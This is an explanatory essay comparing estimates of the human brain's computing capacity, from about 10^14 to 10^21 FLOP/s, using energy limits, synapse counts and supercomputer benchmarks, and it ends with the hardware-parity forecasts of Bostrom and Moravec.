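He called this a lower bound because it leaves out learning, glia, gene activity and protein reactions. He also argued that nobody understands the brain's algorithms well enough to promise that better ones could manage with less computation. Brains also use a lot of energy, so natural selection strongly favors less waste.

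However, evolution had to work with cells, and a design that uses little energy in a cell may be wasteful when a program copies it operation by operation. Programmers also have shortcuts that neurons lack. The fast Fourier transform, which converts a signal into waves and back, often lets them perform a large convolution with far fewer operations. Dettmers himself mentions a way to simulate the spread of charge that takes less computation and is accurate enough to reproduce the activity of real neurons. He chose convolution because programmers can train a convolutional network to store something like memories, and that choice accounts for part of his 10^21 figure.

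The formula also includes work that no simulation would need. It multiplies synapses by branches, which pairs each of 10,000 synapses with each of 250 branches, though a synapse sits on only one branch. A program can handle each synapse once, add up the results on each branch, and then combine the branches, which takes 10,250 steps instead of 2.5 million. The two sets of five time steps multiply the work by another 25, but a program could instead keep a running record of the neuron's state and update it as signals arrive. Together, these changes reduce the total about 6,000-fold, to 1.8 × 10^17, before any correction for the firing rate of 200 or for the synapse count. The formula implies 8.6 × 10^14 synapses, but the figure in the same blog post is about 10^13 for the adult brain.

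A realistic model would need more than one operation per step, so 1.8 × 10^17 is not a reliable estimate of what the brain requires. But if a simple reordering of the sums can remove more than 99.9 percent of the operations, 10^21 cannot be a minimum.

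## Limits set by the brain's energy use and internal communication

The brain may not have enough energy to reach an estimate as high as 10^21 FLOP/s. The most general physical limits are too loose to settle this. Carlsmith cites Seth Lloyd's calculation that a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could perform at most 5 × 10^50 operations per second. The brain's power supply of about 20 watts sets a tighter limit.

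### Landauer's principle

A computer erases a bit when it resets it to 0 regardless of whether it held 0 or 1. Two possible states of the machine become one. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow the total number of possible states to shrink, so the surroundings must gain what the machine has lost, and they gain it as heat. Landauer's principle gives the minimum energy for each erased bit:

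E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature of the surroundings. For the brain, these are the blood and skull, at about 310 kelvin:

- one erasure: 1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 = 3 × 10^-21 joules
- whole brain: 20 / (3 × 10^-21) = 7 × 10^21 erasures per second

Sandberg's limit of about 10^22 is higher mainly because he used 1.3 × 10^-21 joules per bit. Perhaps 40 percent of the 20 watts goes to upkeep rather than signalling, but excluding that share changes the result by less than a factor of two.

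If the brain performed 10^19 operations per second, its energy use would allow about 700 bit erasures per operation, compared with 70 million at 10^14 operations per second. Both figures are within the limit, since adding two 8-bit numbers and keeping only the result erases just eight bits. The large surplus at 10^14 isn't evidence against the lower figure, because the brain doesn't have to be energy-efficient.

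Both figures also describe a computer that matches the brain, and such a computer may perform many operations that don't correspond to any erasure in the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a model of the cell's chemistry would need 10^25 FLOP/s, which is about 1,500 times the maximum number of erasures the brain can perform per second. A program could still need that many operations to simulate the chemistry, but the limit makes it doubtful that the brain's abilities depend on all of them.

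### From erased bits to FLOP/s

A standard FLOP turns two numbers into one, so unless the computer saves an input, it erases at least as many bits as one number contains. Carlsmith calculates that an ideal computer running on the brain's energy could therefore perform at most about 10^21 FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers. Real circuits also erase bits in intermediate steps. The most efficient digital multiplier in a 2011 comparison erases 8 × n² bits to multiply two n-bit numbers, or 512 bits for 8-bit numbers, which lowers the limit to about 10^19 FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives this lower limit little weight because circuits that represent numbers as continuous currents can multiply with 4 to 8 transistors instead of about 3,000.

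These calculations apply to a computer with the brain's energy supply. To get from them to an upper limit on the computing needed to match the brain, Carlsmith also has to assume that a minimal useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit on average, and that one FLOP is enough to reproduce what matters about that operation. If both assumptions hold, 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s is enough.

The first assumption isn't a law of physics, because a program can avoid erasing bits by using reversible operations, whose inputs can be worked out from their outputs. For instance, a multiplier that keeps one input along with the product can recover the other by division, unless the saved input is zero. In theory, programmers can make any computation reversible with a modest increase in time and memory, though some researchers dispute the details. The philosopher of physics David Wallace pointed out to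 Carlsmith that the number of erasures doesn't measure how hard a problem is. Factoring the product of two primes loses no information, so it requires no erasures, yet it can take an enormous number of FLOPs.

Two of the experts Carlsmith consulted nevertheless expected the brain to erase many bits. The physicist Jess Riedel gave the example of a person dodging a rock. Trillions of photons reach the eye, and the brain has to reduce them to a choice between left and right, discarding nearly all of the information. Jared Kaplan, also a physicist, expected roughly one erasure per operation in most computing systems, because a system can do few complicated things with a single bit before erasing it. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, was less sure that erasure is the natural default. He said that if cells could perform useful reversible operations, evolution might have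 relied on them from the start.

The brain is unlikely to perform more than one operation per 3 × 10^-21 joules, because that would require parts that waste almost no energy, and its known parts waste a lot. A typical spike in the cortex uses 10 to 100 billion times kT. Neurons must boost their signals to overcome thermal noise, and neurotransmitters spread by diffusion, which cannot be reversed without spending energy. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computers, thought that some nearly reversible process might still play a part in the brain's computing, since so little is known about how the brain computes, but he saw no sign in biology of what engineers in his field are attempting.

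Christiano's own argument is based on the energy cells get from ATP, not on Landauer's principle. Cells get most of their energy by splitting ATP molecules, each of which releases about 25 kT, so a brain using 20 watts could split at most 2 × 10^20 molecules per second. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to achieve as much as one FLOP does. The table shows how strongly the upper limit on the brain's computing capacity depends on the energy each operation is assumed to need.

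| Assumed minimum cost of one operation | Most operations per second on 20 watts |
|---|---|
| One erased bit | 7 × 10^21 |
| Eight erased bits | 10^21 |
| One ATP molecule | 2 × 10^20 |
| Ten ATP molecules | 2 × 10^19 |
| 512 erased bits (8-bit digital multiplier) | 10^19 |

The last two ceilings are close to the high estimate of 10^19, but neither follows from physics alone. One depends on an expert's judgement of what cells can do, and the other on a type of circuit the brain doesn't contain. Carlsmith concluded that matching the brain is very unlikely to take more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, and that even 10^20 is probably more than enough. He acknowledged that the most persuasive arguments concern the brain's wasteful parts, in which case kT ln 2 has no special importance as an energy per operation. David Wolpert, another physicist, told him that rigorously calculating the brain's limit would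 be a large research project.

### Merkle's estimate from the cost of a nerve impulse

In 1989, Merkle estimated the brain's computing capacity from the energy it uses to send signals. He reasoned that neurons can't compute unless impulses carry information from one synapse to the next, so the energy needed to move an impulse limits the number of synapse operations.

Many axons have a fatty sheath called myelin, with gaps about a millimetre apart. An impulse jumps from gap to gap, and at each jump the membrane discharges and recharges like a capacitor. Merkle calculated the energy this takes:

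- capacitance: 3 × 10^-13 farads for the gap, plus twice that for the sheathed stretch, or 9 × 10^-13 farads
- energy per jump: ½ × 9 × 10^-13 × (0.11 volts)² = 5 × 10^-15 joules
- whole brain: 10 watts / (5 × 10^-15) = 2 × 10^15 jumps per second

He started from a total of 25 watts and reduced it to 10, because much of the energy does no useful computing. He also assumed small gaps and ignored axons without myelin, which use more energy. These last two assumptions raise the number of jumps, and he regarded the result as an upper bound.

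To convert jumps into synapse operations, Merkle needed the average distance between synapses, which textbooks didn't normally give. He estimated it from the time a person takes to recognise an image, about 100 milliseconds. At one millisecond per synapse, a signal could pass through at most 100 synapses in that time, and he thought it probably travels about 100 millimetres. That gives one synapse per millimetre, so each one-millimetre jump counts as one synapse operation, and the brain performs at most 2 × 10^15 synapse operations per second. This is a fifth of his figure from counting synapses and well above his estimate from the retina.

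Merkle's one-millimetre spacing between synapses is far too large. At that spacing, the 164 trillion synapses in the neocortex would need 164 million kilometres of axon, more than the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Merkle followed a signal along a single chain of neurons, but axons branch, and one spike can reach thousands of synapses. He therefore counted far too few synapse operations per millimetre of travel.

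Merkle also left out the energy used at the synapses, and the two errors largely cancel. Carlsmith quotes Lennie's estimate that a spike in the cortex uses 2.4 × 10^9 ATP molecules in total, or about 2.6 × 10^-10 joules. Divided among the roughly 9,400 synapses of an average cortical neuron, that is 2.7 × 10^-14 joules each, about five times Merkle's figure. With Merkle's 10 watts, the brain could then handle about 4 × 10^14 signals per second, within the range of 10^13 to 10^15 that realistic firing rates imply. The match is weak evidence, because Lennie also used this energy per spike to derive a low estimate of firing rates. The calculation doesn't show how many operations a computer needs for each signal.

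### How the cortex divides its energy

Merkle treated communication as a limit on computing. In *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, Levy and Calvert (2021) estimated that the cortex uses only 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication, which includes sending spikes along axons. Both amounts are far below the whole brain's power use of about 20 watts, partly because they cover only the cortex and only energy that reaches cells as ATP.

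If the cortex used 0.1 watts for computation, Landauer's principle would allow it about 3 × 10^19 bit erasures per second. At 10^19 operations per second, that would be only about three erasures per operation. This limit is much tighter than the one for the whole brain, but it depends on where the line is drawn between computation and communication. A spike is both the result of a neuron's computation and the signal that carries that result elsewhere.

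Levy and Calvert also found that neurons produce 10^8 times fewer bits per joule than the theoretical maximum. If Landauer's principle sets that maximum, the cortex's computing produces about 3 × 10^11 bits per second, or 20 per neuron. This figure counts only the information in each neuron's output. A neuron may combine thousands of incoming signals to produce a few bits, and a computer reproducing the neuron might have to process every signal.

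### Traversed edges per second

If communication takes most of the energy, a comparison between brains and computers could start there. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* does this using traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure from supercomputing. In the standard test, a computer builds a large random graph, which is a set of points joined by lines called edges. It then starts at one point and follows edges outwards until it has reached every point it can. Because neighbouring points may be stored far apart in the machine, the score depends more on how fast the computer moves data than on how fast it does arithmetic.

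Nobody can run this test on a brain, but a brain resembles a graph whose points are neurons and whose edges are synapses. AI Impacts counts each spike that arrives at a synapse as one traversed edge:

1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

The American supercomputer Sequoia had the highest score of any computer in 2014, at 2.3 × 10^13, slightly above the bottom of this range. The comparison leaves out communication within neurons and assumes that a spike carries about as much information as a step along an edge. The graphs in the test have up to 2 trillion points with 32 edges each on average, while the brain has about 100 billion neurons with several thousand synapses each. AI Impacts expects this difference to matter little, since the time a search takes depends mostly on the total number of edges.

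AI Impacts then compared TEPS with FLOP/s in eight supercomputers and found a fairly steady ratio of 500 to 600 FLOP/s per TEPS. If the brain had the same ratio, it would perform the equivalent of about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

This is another form of component counting, with 500 to 600 operations per signal. Most authors choose that number by considering what a synapse or dendrite does, but here it comes entirely from the balance that engineers chose between processors and wiring.

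Later machines show how much that balance can change. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku performs 442 × 10^15 FLOP/s, according to TOP500 (2026), a ranking of supercomputers by arithmetic speed. Graph500, which ranks them by speed at graph searches, lists it at 1.39 × 10^14 TEPS. Fugaku's ratio of FLOP/s to TEPS is therefore about 3,200, which would raise the brain's range to between 6 × 10^16 and 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Designers can evidently combine communication and arithmetic in very different proportions, since a machine in Wuhan with a system built for processing graphs reaches 1.15 × 10^14 TEPS with 252 nodes, while Fugaku uses 152,064.

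The brain also evolved under different energy constraints from those on chips. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites a comparison in which fetching two numbers from memory takes about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. A chip can reduce the energy spent on fetching by reusing numbers it has already fetched, whereas a synapse stores its weight where the brain uses it. There is little reason to expect the same ratio of communication to computing in brains and chips.

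Christiano suggested a simpler method to Carlsmith. If all we know about two machines is that they are about equally good at communication, the best guess is that they are about equally good at computing too. Allowing about 10 bits per spike, he estimated that the brain sends 10^11 bytes per second over short distances and 10^9 over long ones. A V100 graphics processor moves 10^12 bytes per second to and from its memory and 3 × 10^11 to other chips. The V100 is faster on both measures, so by this reasoning the brain's computing capacity should be equivalent to at most the V100's 10^14 FLOP/s.

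Comparing memory instead gives a very different answer. A V100 holds about 3 × 10^10 bytes, so at one byte per synapse, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would fill about 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together perform 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. There is no evidence on whether memory or communication is the better guide, so the method can support a figure close to either of the two best-known estimates. Carlsmith had not checked the inputs and put little weight on the result.

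### The dispute over the brain's efficiency

Jacob Cannell argued on LessWrong that the brain is close to the best that physics allows. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports on a contest to test this argument and summarises the main claim, that no device can improve on the brain's speed, energy efficiency or memory bandwidth without doing worse on at least one of the others.

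Cannell points out that a bit using only Landauer's minimum energy is useless, because thermal noise is as likely as not to flip it. A reliable bit needs up to about 10^-19 joules. He models a wire or axon as a row of tiles, each a nanometre long, and each tile uses this much energy to copy the bit from the tile before it. He estimates that the brain has about 10^18 nanometres of wiring, so carrying 10 bits per second along all of it would take about one watt. He also assumes that each synaptic signal involves a multiplication with about 8-bit precision. Doing this with a continuous current takes about 100,000 charged particles, or 10^-15 joules, so 10^14 to 10^15 signals per second would use another 0.1 to 1 watt. On these estimates, the brain's actual consumption would be only about ten times the minimum.

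If Cannell is right about synapses, the brain has enough energy for the lower of the two best-known estimates of its speed but not the higher. At 10^-15 joules per operation, 10^14 operations per second take 0.1 watts, while 10^19 take 10,000 watts, 500 times the brain's 20 watts. Less precise operations need much less energy, however. At the 4.7 bits that Bartol's team measured, Cannell's formula gives about 700 particles per operation instead of 100,000, and 10^19 operations per second would take about 100 watts. That is still about five times what the brain uses, but operations cruder than a 4.7-bit multiplication would take even less energy.

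The most damaging reply is that Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit but none for moving it a given distance along a wire. When the voltage at one end of a short wire changes, the voltage along the rest changes at almost the same time, so there is no row of separate bits for the wire to copy and erase. One contestant, spxtr, showed that an ordinary coaxial cable carries signals using less energy than Cannell's supposed minimum, which is enough to refute a universal limit. The contest's organiser, who had once given a talk in support of Cannell's view, now considers the tile model "likely invalid".

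Giving up the tile model removes the reason for thinking that engineers face the same limit as the brain, but it doesn't show that the brain is wasteful. Axons aren't metal cables, and cells may have no better way to send a signal. Cannell's estimate for synapses doesn't depend on the tiles, but it is hard to compare with the shortfall of 10^8 that Levy and Calvert found. They measured neurons against an ideal number of bits per joule, while Cannell estimated the energy a precise multiplication would need in a device that handles every signal separately. A neuron can use close to the minimum energy for thousands of multiplications and still use a lot of energy for each bit it produces.

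A comment on the *Award Ceremony* post objects more broadly that a count of synaptic operations, unlike a FLOP/s rating, does not guarantee a matching number of results. A computer rated at a million FLOP/s can take in a million pairs of numbers and return a million results every second. Even if every synapse worked with perfect efficiency, a different design might do the same task with far fewer operations.

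Energy use also constrains engineers less than it constrained the brain's evolution. A participant in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* pointed out that a machine could use 1,000 times as much power as a brain and still be affordable. It would use 20 kilowatts, which costs two dollars an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

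## Where the factor of 100,000 between the two figures comes from

The brain's energy supply does not rule out either 10^14 or 10^19 operations per second, so the gap between them has to come from the assumptions behind each figure. Those assumptions are easier to compare per neuron or per synapse. With 10^11 neurons, the two figures work out to 1,000 and 100 million operations per second per neuron. With 10^15 synapses, they work out to 0.1 and 10,000 operations per second per synapse.

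At 0.1 operations per second for each synapse, a computer can perform at most one operation per signal, because a synapse receives a signal every one to ten seconds on average. That leaves no operations for computing when each neuron fires or for changing the synapses as the brain learns. The 1,000 operations per second for each neuron are also too few for the simplest spiking models, which take at least 5,000 by the figures Carlsmith uses. A computer of this speed can match the brain only if its programs do the work of many neurons at once, as Moravec intended. At 10^19 operations per second, a program could use 10,000 to 100,000 operations on each signal, or simulate every neuron as about 83 Hodgkin-Huxley compartments at 1.2 million operations per second each.

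### Dividing the gap

Moravec multiplied the retina's work by a ratio of sizes, while the reconstruction of 10^19 multiplies synapses, signals and operations per signal. The two calculations have no number in common, so a line-by-line comparison is impossible. Another way to divide the gap is to start from the reconstruction and replace its numbers one at a time:

- 10^15 synapses × 100 signals per second × 100 operations per signal: 10^19
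- one operation per signal instead of 100: 10^17
- one signal per second instead of 100: 10^15
- 2 × 10^14 synapses instead of 10^15: 2 × 10^14
- Moravec's estimate: 10^14

Operations per signal and signal rates each account for a factor of 100, the number of synapses accounts for a factor of 5, and a factor of 2 is left over. Taking the steps in any order gives the same factors.

The gap breaks down differently for other calculations that reach about 10^19. The table compares three of them with Moravec's 10^14, using the same replacement values. Shares are in orders of magnitude, so 2.0 is a factor of 100 and 0.3 is a factor of 2. A negative share means the calculation used fewer synapses than the replacement value.

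| Source of the difference | Reconstruction, 10^19 | Kurzweil, 2 × 10^19 | Emulation scenario of 2025, 1.4 × 10^19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of synapses | 0.7 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| How often the computer works on each synapse | 2.0 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Operations each time | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Left over | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 5.0 | 5.3 | 5.1 |

The number of synapses contributes least to the gap in all three columns, and it is the only one of these numbers that electron micrographs can provide. Firing rates account for a factor of 100 in the first two columns but for none of the gap in the last, because the program there updates every synapse 10,000 times per second whether or not a signal arrives. Better recordings of neurons would therefore lower some estimates of 10^19 but not others.

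The remaining factor of 2 suggests that Moravec's programs would hardly have to be more efficient than a simple count of signals, but that depends on how he scaled from the retina to the brain. With the retina's actual size, his method gives 2.5 × 10^12 to 8 × 10^12 operations per second, so his programs would have to use 25 to 80 times fewer operations than the count. If each synapse receives only 0.1 signals per second, they would have to use 2.5 to 8 times fewer.

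### Measurements and choices

The next table gives a low and a high value for each source of disagreement, where "low" means the value that leads to a lower total. The last row applies only to estimates scaled up from the retina.

| Source | Low value and reason | High value and reason | High total ÷ low total | Measurement or choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 1.6 × 10^14, the count for the neocortex alone | 10^15, the top of the usual range | 6 | Measurement |
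| Signals per second at each synapse | 0.1, from the cortex's energy supply | 10, from recordings of active neurons | 100 | Measurement |
| Operations per signal | 1, to add a single weight | 1,000, to model dendrites in detail | 1,000 | Choice of level of detail |
| Saving from efficient code | 1,000-fold, if one routine replaces a thousand neurons | None, if every neuron has to be there | 1,000 | Choice of what counts as a match; nobody has measured the possible saving |
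| Brain relative to retina | 10^3, by neurons | 10^6, by synapses | 1,000 | Choice between measured ratios |

Even a rate of 10 signals per second is hard to reconcile with the brain's energy use. Carlsmith cites Lennie's calculation that an average of 1.8 spikes per second in the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and that 13 would use more than the whole body. The first two rows are also linked, because a spike uses more energy when it reaches more synapses, so a brain with 10^15 synapses probably can't have a high firing rate as well.

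The number of operations per signal is partly an empirical matter, because only some details of a synapse affect what a person can do. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 operations to follow a signal's effect over 20 milliseconds. Two of the experts Carlsmith consulted thought a program could summarise that effect easily or leave it out. Learning may only roughly double the total. In gradient descent, the standard way to train artificial networks, working out how to change the weights takes about as much computation as running the network. Three of the neuroscientists favoured a similar increase for the brain, though nobody knows which learning method it uses.

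The counting formula leaves out the work of computing when each neuron fires, which could require about as much computation as the synapses. There are 1,000 to 10,000 times fewer neurons than synapses, but a program may have to check a thousand or more times per second whether each neuron fires, while a typical synapse receives at most about one signal per second. Carlsmith allows 100 to a million FLOP/s for each neuron, or 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons, the same range he found for the synapses.

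To show how much computation efficient code might save, Carlsmith applies component counting to a computer chip. A V100 graphics processor has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times per second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might count one operation per transistor per tick and estimate its speed at 2 × 10^19 operations per second. The chip actually performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate is too high by a factor of about 200,000, about twice the gap between the two estimates for the brain.

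The resemblance is a coincidence, and neurons may not correspond to transistors. But the example shows that counting parts can produce an error of this size even when the count is exact. Similarly, one program that simulated the 6502 processor transistor by transistor used about a million clock ticks of a modern computer for every tick of the original. Carlsmith also warns of the opposite error, where a count is too low because it omits parts that do some of the computing.

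### Changing two or three numbers

Small changes to several factors add up quickly. The calculations below all use 3 × 10^14 synapses:

- 1 signal per second, 10 operations per signal: 3 × 10^15
- 0.1 signals per second, 1 operation per signal: 3 × 10^13
- 10 signals per second, 100 operations per signal: 3 × 10^17
- 0.1 signals per second, 1 operation per signal, and a hundredfold saving from efficient code: 3 × 10^11

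Two changes move the total by a factor of 10,000, and a third widens the range to a factor of a million. Some experts support each value in these lines, although few people would defend all the extreme ones together. Replacing the signal rate with 1,000 updates per second, as many simulation programs do, raises the total to 3 × 10^18 with 10 operations per update and 3 × 10^19 with 100.

Carlsmith gives two reasons to expect errors in the factors to be correlated, which would make them less likely to cancel and extreme totals more likely. First, if the chemistry inside synapses evolved to compute, the chemistry inside dendrites probably did too, and both would raise the number of operations. Second, his impression is that experts tend to favour either simple models or complicated ones throughout, so one mistaken preference could affect several factors.

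### Averaging the exponents

Moravec's figure of 10^14 is for programs that do the brain's work by any efficient method, while Kurzweil offered 10^19 as an upper bound for copying a particular person. If both were uncertain estimates of the same quantity, it would be reasonable to average the exponents and get 10^16.5, or about 3 × 10^16. The pocket calculator in the first section shows why this doesn't work for different quantities. Matching its sums took one operation per second, and simulating its circuits took 5 billion. Averaging those exponents gives about 70,000 operations per second, which is far more than the sums need and far too few to simulate the circuits.

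Uncertainty about how much detail matters doesn't justify the average either. If a forecaster thinks the brain's abilities are equally likely to require 10^14 or 10^19, the average will be about 300 times too high in one case and 300 times too low in the other. Giving a probability for each range, as Carlsmith does, is more informative.

### Carlsmith's probabilities

Overall, Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, provided someone can write the software, which he warns could be very difficult. He puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10 percent. He gives no finer probabilities for the minimum speed, because the minimum depends on how efficient the best possible programs are, which he did not investigate.

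He does give them for the narrower question of how fast a computer must be to run one kind of brain model. The model must match the brain's abilities and have a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, and the units and connections must play roughly the same roles as the neurons and synapses.

| FLOP/s the model needs | Probability | A main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^13 | 15% | Neurons may fire less than 0.1 times per second, or one operation may cover several spikes |
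| 10^13 to 10^15 | 30% | One operation per signal and a simple neuron model may be enough |
| 10^15 to 10^17 | 30% | Learning and dendrites may take up to a hundred times more |
| 10^17 to 10^21 | 20% | Synapses may need an update at every time step, or neurons may be as complex as the large networks that imitate them |
| Above 10^21 | 5% | The experts and the arguments from energy may be wrong |

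His median is about 10^15. If the probability in each row is spread evenly over its powers of ten, there is about a 30 percent chance that 10^14 is enough for such a model and a 15 percent chance that it needs more than 10^19. That leaves a 55 percent chance that the requirement lies between these two figures, which are the best known.

The model also has to represent each neuron separately, so it can't use the shortcut Moravec's estimate depends on. The chance that 10^14 is enough to do the brain's work by any method should therefore be higher than 30 percent. These probabilities are Carlsmith's own judgements about unsettled science. His training is in philosophy, and he writes that the probabilities were still shifting late in his project.

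### Why "the brain's FLOP/s" has no single meaning

Carlsmith at first expected to find an agreed definition of the brain's FLOP/s that he had not come across, but he came to doubt that one exists. He compares the problem to asking how many bricks are equivalent to an old steel bridge. An engineer can say how many bricks would be enough to build a bridge that does the same job, but "equivalent" has no meaning until someone says what the comparison is for. Carlsmith considers four ways to define the brain's FLOP/s and finds a difficulty with each.

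One definition of the brain's computing capacity is the smallest number of FLOP/s that could perform its tasks by any method. This minimum is definite in principle, but studying the brain can show only that a given speed is enough. Paul Christiano thought the brain might use most of its resources on some tasks that it performs almost as efficiently as possible. If so, the brain's own workings would be a good guide to the minimum, but Carlsmith did not test the idea.

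Requiring the program to resemble the brain removes the need to find the best possible program, but someone must then decide how close the resemblance has to be. A program might divide its work into two halves, as the brain does between its hemispheres, but do everything within each half in a way no brain does. Most people would not call that a simulation of the brain, but it is hard to say how much resemblance is enough.

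Asking for the brain's "algorithm" doesn't settle how many operations to count. Carlsmith's example is a 6502 chip running the video game Donkey Kong. An engineer can correctly describe how the chip plays the game in terms of its transistors, its logic gates (small circuits that combine bits), the circuits that add numbers, or its overall design. Reproducing each description takes a different number of operations.

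A definition could instead cover only systems that people are able to build. Of these definitions, Carlsmith prefers the computing speed of the first human-built system to perform these tasks. It is the most relevant to AI forecasts, but estimating it requires predicting future research as well as knowledge of the brain.

The remaining approach treats the brain as a computer with its own processing speed. The estimate then depends on which events one counts, because the brain opens and closes many more ion channels each second than it sends signals across synapses. Carlsmith proposes testing any rule for what to count by applying it to a V100, where it should give the 10^14 FLOP/s that the chip performs. Counting transistors does not give that figure.

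One definition that does fairly well measures a machine's computing capacity as the lowest speed that would be enough for every task a perfect programmer could make it perform. Even a perfect programmer can't get more than 10^14 FLOP/s out of a V100. Applying this definition to a brain requires deciding what counts as programming it. Teaching a person new skills seems to count, while rebuilding their neurons into a different device does not, and Carlsmith leaves open where to draw the line.

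### Values in papers of 2025 and 2026

Authors who use the brain as a yardstick for AI mostly choose values near the middle of Carlsmith's range. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that the hardest tasks to automate take about as much computing as a human brain. Its developers start from Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, or about 3 × 10^22 FLOP per year. They raise this to 10^24 FLOP per year (about 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s) because they consider the brain highly efficient, and they allow for an error of a factor of 100 either way.

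That adjustment makes sense as a guess that the programs people write will be less efficient than the brain. It is harder to defend as a correction to Carlsmith, who considered the efficiency of biological computing and still found the arguments for lower figures stronger.

Sharma (2026) estimates the brain's capacity at 10^16 FLOP/s, within a range of 10^15 to 10^17, in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, a paper on how much machine thinking a civilisation's energy could support. Sharma counts signals at synapses as floating-point operations and adjusts for the roughly 95 percent of neural energy that goes to communication. An energy share does not by itself give a number of operations, so this is weak support for the exact value. Sharma also cites Sandberg and Bostrom for the range, though their own estimates run from 10^15 to 10^43.

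Sharma acknowledges that the amount of computation in a brain has "no canonical answer" and uses 10^16 FLOP/s only to make large numbers easier to picture. By the paper's figures, all the energy humanity now uses could power about 2 × 10^25 FLOP/s of AI computing. That equals 2 billion brains at 10^16 FLOP/s each, 200 billion at 10^14, or 2 million at 10^19.

In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s for the human brain but doubts that FLOP/s is a good common unit. Chips run faster on numbers with fewer bits, but each operation is then less precise. By Sharma's figures, Nvidia's B200 chip performs about 4 × 10^12 operations per joule with 16-bit numbers and 4 × 10^13 with 4-bit ones. Two authors who agreed about the brain could therefore report FLOP/s figures that differ by a factor of ten because they assumed different numbers of bits.

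Papers that model the brain itself give higher values. The lower of Ma and Guo's two maxima is the top of a range that starts at 8.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s and assumes 1,000 to 10,000 operations per spike and 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second. At one spike per second, the same numbers of operations would give only about 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s. Zanichelli and colleagues' figure of about 10^19 FLOP/s is for an emulation. Much of the disagreement among recent values therefore comes from the different purposes of the estimates.

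### What further measurements could settle

A better count of the brain's synapses would narrow the gap by a factor of about six at most. A reliable average firing rate, measured with methods that also detect neurons that rarely fire, could narrow it by a factor of up to 100. Both are ordinary measurements. Evidence from the brain's energy use already favours the lower firing rates.

Finding the number of operations per signal is harder, because researchers have to learn which details of a neuron affect what an animal can do. Carlsmith suggests simulating a simple animal, such as the worm *C. elegans*, well enough to reproduce its behaviour and the activity of its neurons in many conditions. Researchers could then simplify the simulation step by step until it failed. The simplest version that still worked would show how much detail is needed to simulate a worm's nervous system, though simulating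 human neurons might require more.

He also proposes looking for the smallest networks that can predict the output of retinal cells, or imitate a detailed neuron model, at each level of accuracy. He further suggests extending Moravec's estimate to the retina's other known functions, while still counting only the computation each function needs, not what it would take to reproduce the exact timing of spikes. That would help explain why estimates for the retina alone range from 10^9 to 10^14.

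To measure how much less computation efficient code would need, researchers could test whether a program can do the same task as a group of neurons by tracking only the few independent ways in which their activity varies, as Carlsmith describes. They would have to repeat the test in many parts of the brain, and for learning as well as for skills already learned.

Estimates also depend on which tasks the computer has to perform, and that is a choice people must make without a measurement to settle it. The cerebellum holds about 80 percent of the brain's neurons, but some people born without one reportedly have only mildly impaired intelligence. Carlsmith includes it because he wants a speed that is enough for everything a brain can do, and skills such as calligraphy and neurosurgery probably depend on the cerebellum. Someone interested only in written work might reasonably leave it out.

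We also can't determine by measurement how closely the computer has to resemble the brain, because that depends on what the computer is for. Engineers know the design of a V100 completely, but simulating its transistors still takes far more computing than doing its arithmetic. Even if we knew the brain just as completely, a company that wanted a program to do a person's job might be able to use a much slower computer than a laboratory that wanted to copy the person.

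## Forecasts that waited for computers as fast as a brain

Forecasters have used estimates of the brain's speed to predict when machines will match people. They measure how quickly computers are improving and extend that trend to the year a computer will be as fast as the brain. This is called the hardware-parity argument, and it gives a date only for the hardware. To date human-level AI, a forecaster must also assume that the right software will be ready at about the same time or soon afterwards.

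### The dates

Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second, and assumed that speeds would double every 12 to 18 months:

- to reach 10^14: 67 times faster, or 6 doublings, which take 6 to 9 years
- to reach 10^17: 67,000 times faster, or 16 doublings, which take 16 to 24 years

That gives about 2004 to 2007 for 10^14 and 2014 to 2022 for 10^17. The dates he published were slightly later, 2004 to 2008 and 2015 to 2024. They applied to the world's best supercomputers, and he thought AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years longer for machines that fast. His article outlined a case for superhuman AI by about 2033. In a note added in 2008, he said that one could also make a case against it, and that he thought superhuman AI had less than a 50 percent chance of arriving by then.

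Moravec based his date on price. The largest supercomputers of 1998 performed a few million MIPS, and he expected their successors to pass his figure of 100 million within ten years. But he thought nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to do what any person can do when it could be solving physics problems. Humanlike machines would make economic sense, he thought, once their computers cost about $1,000. Computer capacity had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s. At that pace, he predicted, cheap machines, including home computers, would reach 100 million MIPS in the 2020s.

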